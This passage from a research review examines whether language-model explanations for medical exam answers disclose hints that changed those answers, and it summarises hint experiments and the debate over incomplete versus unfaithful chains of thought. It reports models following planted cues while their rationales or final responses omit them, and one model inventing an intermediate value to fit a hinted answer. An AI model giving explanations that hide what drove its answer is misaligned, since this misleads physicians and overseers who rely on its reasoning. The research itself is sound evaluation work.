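GPT-4o answered 58 of the original questions correctly and 33 of the changed ones, so at least 25 of its 58 correct answers (43%) depended on seeing the right option in the list. For DeepSeek-R1, the minimum is six of 63 (10%). Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on matching familiar patterns than on reasoning.

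The changed questions are also harder, which may explain some of the fall in scores. On an ordinary question, a model only has to decide which option fits best. To choose "None of the other answers", it has to be confident that every other option is wrong. Many exam questions ask for the "most appropriate" next step, so a second-best option can look acceptable. In the published example, the original answer was "Reassurance", so a model must reject all the other options without seeing reassurance among them. Models may also be reluctant to choose "None of the other answers" because it is seldom correct in their training data. Bedi and colleagues did not give the changed questions to physicians, so there is no human score to compare with the models' results.

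Choosing the best of the listed options is a legitimate way to answer a multiple-choice question, and a rationale that compares them may be both sound and faithful. A fall in accuracy shows that the model's method does not carry over to a question without the expected answer, but not what, if anything, was wrong with its reasons for the original answer. Reading the reasoning chains, which the paper does not report doing, could narrow down the explanation. If a model named the missing answer and then settled for another option, it had worked out the medicine but failed to handle the question format. If it argued confidently for a wrong option without ever mentioning the missing answer, it had probably depended on the list to supply that answer.

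## Whether explanations disclose a hint that changed the answer

If a researcher deletes one finding from a case and the model's answer stays the same, another finding may have been enough to support the answer. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by adding a hint that points to one option. They then find the questions on which the model switches to that option and check whether its rationale mentions the hint.

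Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, described by Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), they reordered the options in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option they had chosen.

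### Why a hint gives clearer evidence than an ablation

The two prompts are identical except for the hint. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the researcher knows the hint was one cause and can check whether the rationale mentions it. In an ablation, researchers instead start with the reasons the model gave and test whether they affected the answer.

Models also change their answers for no apparent reason, but they seldom choose the hinted option by chance. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* checks this on 444 questions that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had first answered correctly. When the researchers repeated the questions without a hint, 20.5% of the new answers were wrong, but only 5.2% were the wrong option that the hints would later point to. When they added a line to the prompt saying that this option was correct,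 the model chose it 86.0% of the time.

Planting a hint in a question can show that a rationale left out one cause of the answer, but it can't show that the reasons the rationale does give played no part. Ordinary exam questions contain no hints, so the share of hints that go unmentioned doesn't measure how many ordinary rationales are unfaithful.

### Hints on MedQA questions

Afolabi and colleagues ran their hint experiment on the same 100 MedQA questions and three models as their redaction test. They asked each question without a hint, with a line stating that the right option was correct, and with a line stating that a wrong option was correct.

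| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91 | 89 | 87 |
| **Hint to the right option** | | | |
| Correct | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Answers changed | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Explanations found to mention the hint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hint to a wrong option** | | | |
| Chose the hinted option | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Explanations found to mention the hint | 0 | 51 | 0 |

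Claude mentioned the hint in its explanations for 51 of the 100 questions, including some on which it did not follow the hint. It chose the hinted option on 41 of those 51 questions and on 39 of the 49 where it did not mention the hint. Claude was therefore about equally likely to follow the hint whether or not it mentioned it, and about half of the answers that followed a wrong hint had explanations that did not mention it.

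Hints to the right option matter most here because they produce correct answers. For ChatGPT-5 and Claude, every changed answer must have gone from wrong to right. For Gemini, the figures imply that 13 answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In total, the models had got 33 answers wrong without the hint and right with it, about 11% of all the correct answers they gave with a hint to the right option. A few might have changed anyway, but the models scored between 86% and 93% on these questions under three different prompts without hints, so chance would not have corrected nearly all of their mistakes.

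As far as the researchers could detect, the explanations for these 33 answers gave reasons other than the hint. But the questions contained the same clinical findings when the model answered them incorrectly without the hint, so those findings alone were not enough to produce the right answers.

The other 266 correct answers are harder to interpret because the models had already chosen the same options without the hint. The hint may have had no effect on these answers, so explanations that left it out may not have been misleading.

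Claude mentioned about half of the wrong hints but none of the right ones. One possible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the case, which gives the model something to explain. Another is that the researchers' text search may have missed mentions of right hints. It looked for phrases such as "based on the hint" and "the hint suggests", but not for "the hint confirms", which a model is more likely to write when the hint is right. The researchers found no errors when they checked a sample by hand, though they describe their figures as lower bounds.

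Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of the original position test. They showed the models three example questions whose answers were all B, followed by a question whose answer was not B. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but it had hardly influenced the answers, so there was almost nothing to disclose.

### Seven kinds of hint

A flat statement of the answer is only one kind of hint. Ji, Guo and colleagues, in *MedOmni-45°*, used seven kinds with 1,804 medical multiple-choice questions, 500 of them from MedMCQA. The hints were:

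- an appeal to a clinical guideline
- a suggestion from the user
- highlighting on one option
- a tip from a doubtful source
- an answer embedded in structured data
- a scoring rule that favoured one option
- a reference to an answer that the model had supposedly given before

Each kind of hint came in two versions that favoured different options. The researchers gave each of seven models 15 prompts per question, including one without a hint.

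The paper uses two measures of safety. Anti-sycophancy is the share of hinted prompts on which the model does not switch from its original answer to the hinted one. "CoT faithfulness" is meant to measure whether the model acknowledges the hint when it does switch. The paper's formula for faithfulness divides acknowledged switches by all hinted prompts, which would give a model a low score if it rarely switched. A figure caption instead describes the measure as a conditional probability, meaning the share of switches in which the model acknowledges the hint. The caption is almost certainly right, because QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, scored up to 84% on faithfulness and was also better than average at resisting hints. To score 84% under the formula, it would have had to switch to the hinted answer on at least 84% of hinted prompts.

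GPT-4o scored only 20% to 30% on acknowledgement, although it resisted hints better than the open models. Acknowledgement averaged below 10% when the hint was an answer embedded in structured data or a reference to a supposed earlier answer. The researchers left o4-mini out of this measure because it often declined to write out its reasoning.

The "45°" in the name refers to a graph that plots safety, which combines the two measures, against accuracy without hints. A model with equal scores on both lies on the 45° line. QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81°, but had the lowest accuracy of the seven models (78.2%). The angle measures how balanced the two scores are, so a model that scored 40% on both would rank above QwQ-32B. The acknowledgement score is more informative about disclosure.

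Ji and colleagues also compared acknowledgement with resistance across models. The two were unrelated on the paper's own questions (a correlation of −0.03), but had a correlation of −0.72 on the MedMCQA questions. This negative correlation means that the models that gave in more also disclosed more, although Ji and colleagues interpret it as a sign of the opposite. The correlation is based on only about six models.

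### Disclosure in the reasoning trace and in the response

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* compares what a model discloses about the same answer in its reasoning trace and in its response to the user. The researchers used 1,153 medical questions and two kinds of false cue. One was a bare answer, such as "The correct answer is D." The other was an invented medical claim that supported a wrong option, such as that a certain segment of the liver drains into the left bile duct system.

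They tested the small DeepSeek-R1 model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, whose reasoning trace is hidden. The table covers only the answers that followed the false cue. The last two rows are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

| Share with no mention of the cue | DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 12% | 2% | Hidden |
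| Response | 42% | 62% | 64% |
| Response, after a bare answer | 77% | 90% | 84% |
| Response, after an invented claim | 1% | 17% | 5% |

The two open models nearly always mentioned the cue in their traces but often left it out of their responses. A grader who read only gpt-oss-120b's responses would conclude that the model usually concealed the cue.

The last two rows differ partly because mentions were counted differently. For an invented claim, the model judge counted any sentence that repeated the claim, even if the model presented it as its own knowledge and didn't reveal that it came from the prompt. For a bare answer, the response had to refer to the statement itself. The low figures in the last row therefore show that models repeated the false claims they relied on, which gives a physician something to check, but not that they disclosed where the claims came from.

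Even a reader looking for outside influence may miss it. The researchers gave a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, the question without the cue and a list of warning signs, and asked it to judge whether something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. It caught 78% of the affected answers from gpt-oss-120b's traces but only 19% from GPT-5.4's responses, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of answers given without a cue. These detection rates may be too high because the researchers drew up the list from the same data.

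All the cues in this comparison were false. Among these three medical studies, only Afolabi and colleagues report disclosure separately for hints that pointed to the right answer.

### How the medical results compare with general questions

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on general exam questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

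Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models with the same six categories of hint and found that they acknowledged hints much more often. They did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the hint had changed the answer, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his criterion for acknowledgement was broader.

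The scoring method greatly affected the disclosure rate. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a method that began with a keyword search found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of the affected cases, while a model judge that had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint found one in 53.9%. QwQ-32B, the best model in *MedOmni-45°*, had the second-lowest rate of Young's 12 models, at 56.3%. Disclosure rates therefore depend on the model, the type of hint and the scoring method, so the medical and general rates are not directly comparable.

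Young found the same gap between reasoning traces and final responses. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the responses.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Researchers disagree about whether a rationale that omits a hint is unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that it may be merely incomplete, since no text can report everything a model computes. A rationale might leave out the hint and still describe other things that contributed to the answer.

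They support this with three experiments on small models and general questions. In the first, they sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentioned the hint. If *n* chains moved to the hinted answer and *c* of them mentioned the hint, that chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model given a professor's opinion, it came close to 90% with 16 chains. For the two Llama models it stayed below 50%, and for two other kinds of hint extra sampling made little difference to any of the models.

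Most individual chains could omit the hint even with the 90% result. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the omission to tight limits on length, but drawing more chains does not make any of them longer. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but someone reading a rationale for an exam answer normally sees only one, so the rate for a single chain is the relevant one.

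Their second experiment applied other tests of faithfulness to the chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. In one test, the researchers trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For some models, more than half of these chains passed. This is evidence that the content of the steps affected the answer, but it doesn't show why the model wrote those steps.

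The third experiment is the most persuasive. The researchers took a chain of thought that had been influenced by a hint but never mentioned it, and gave it to the model along with the question, without the hint. The model became more likely to choose the hinted answer, so the chain itself carried some of the hint's influence.

Medical questions give a similar result. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* selected 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek-R1 model had followed a false cue without mentioning it. The researchers removed the cue from each question, added progressively longer portions of the trace, and let the model finish. When the cue had been an invented claim, the wrong answer typically reached a 50% chance about a third of the way through the trace. When it had been a bare answer, this happened about 72% of the way through. The researchers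 had no comparable traces from questions without a cue, so the later rise may just reflect when the model normally commits to an answer.

These traces evidently affected the answers. But reasoning that a model had distorted to fit a hint would also push it towards the hinted answer, so passing this test does not show that a rationale fully explains the decision.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a chain of thought need not report every computation but must disclose all the critical causes of the answer. By that definition, an explanation that omits a hint that decided the answer is unfaithful, so part of the dispute is about what "unfaithful" means. They acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of it is still dangerous.

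They also cite a case in which the chain was misleading as well as incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. The medical equivalent would be a model that describes the patient's findings in whatever way supports the hinted disease.

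Suppose a model diagnoses the infant with silver hair correctly only when a hint names Chediak-Higashi syndrome, and its rationale cites the albinism and the vacuoles. Given Zaman and Srivastava's evidence, the hint may have drawn the model's attention to those findings, and writing them down may have helped it settle on the answer. The rationale would then be a partial account, but it would still fail Barez and colleagues' standard because it omits the hint, without which the model would have answered differently. In the published version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava make the limited claim that the absence of hint words alone does not prove that a chain is unfaithful. Their absence also does not prove that no hint influenced the answer, so a physician can use such a rationale to check the diagnosis but not to predict what the model would say about a similar patient without the hint.
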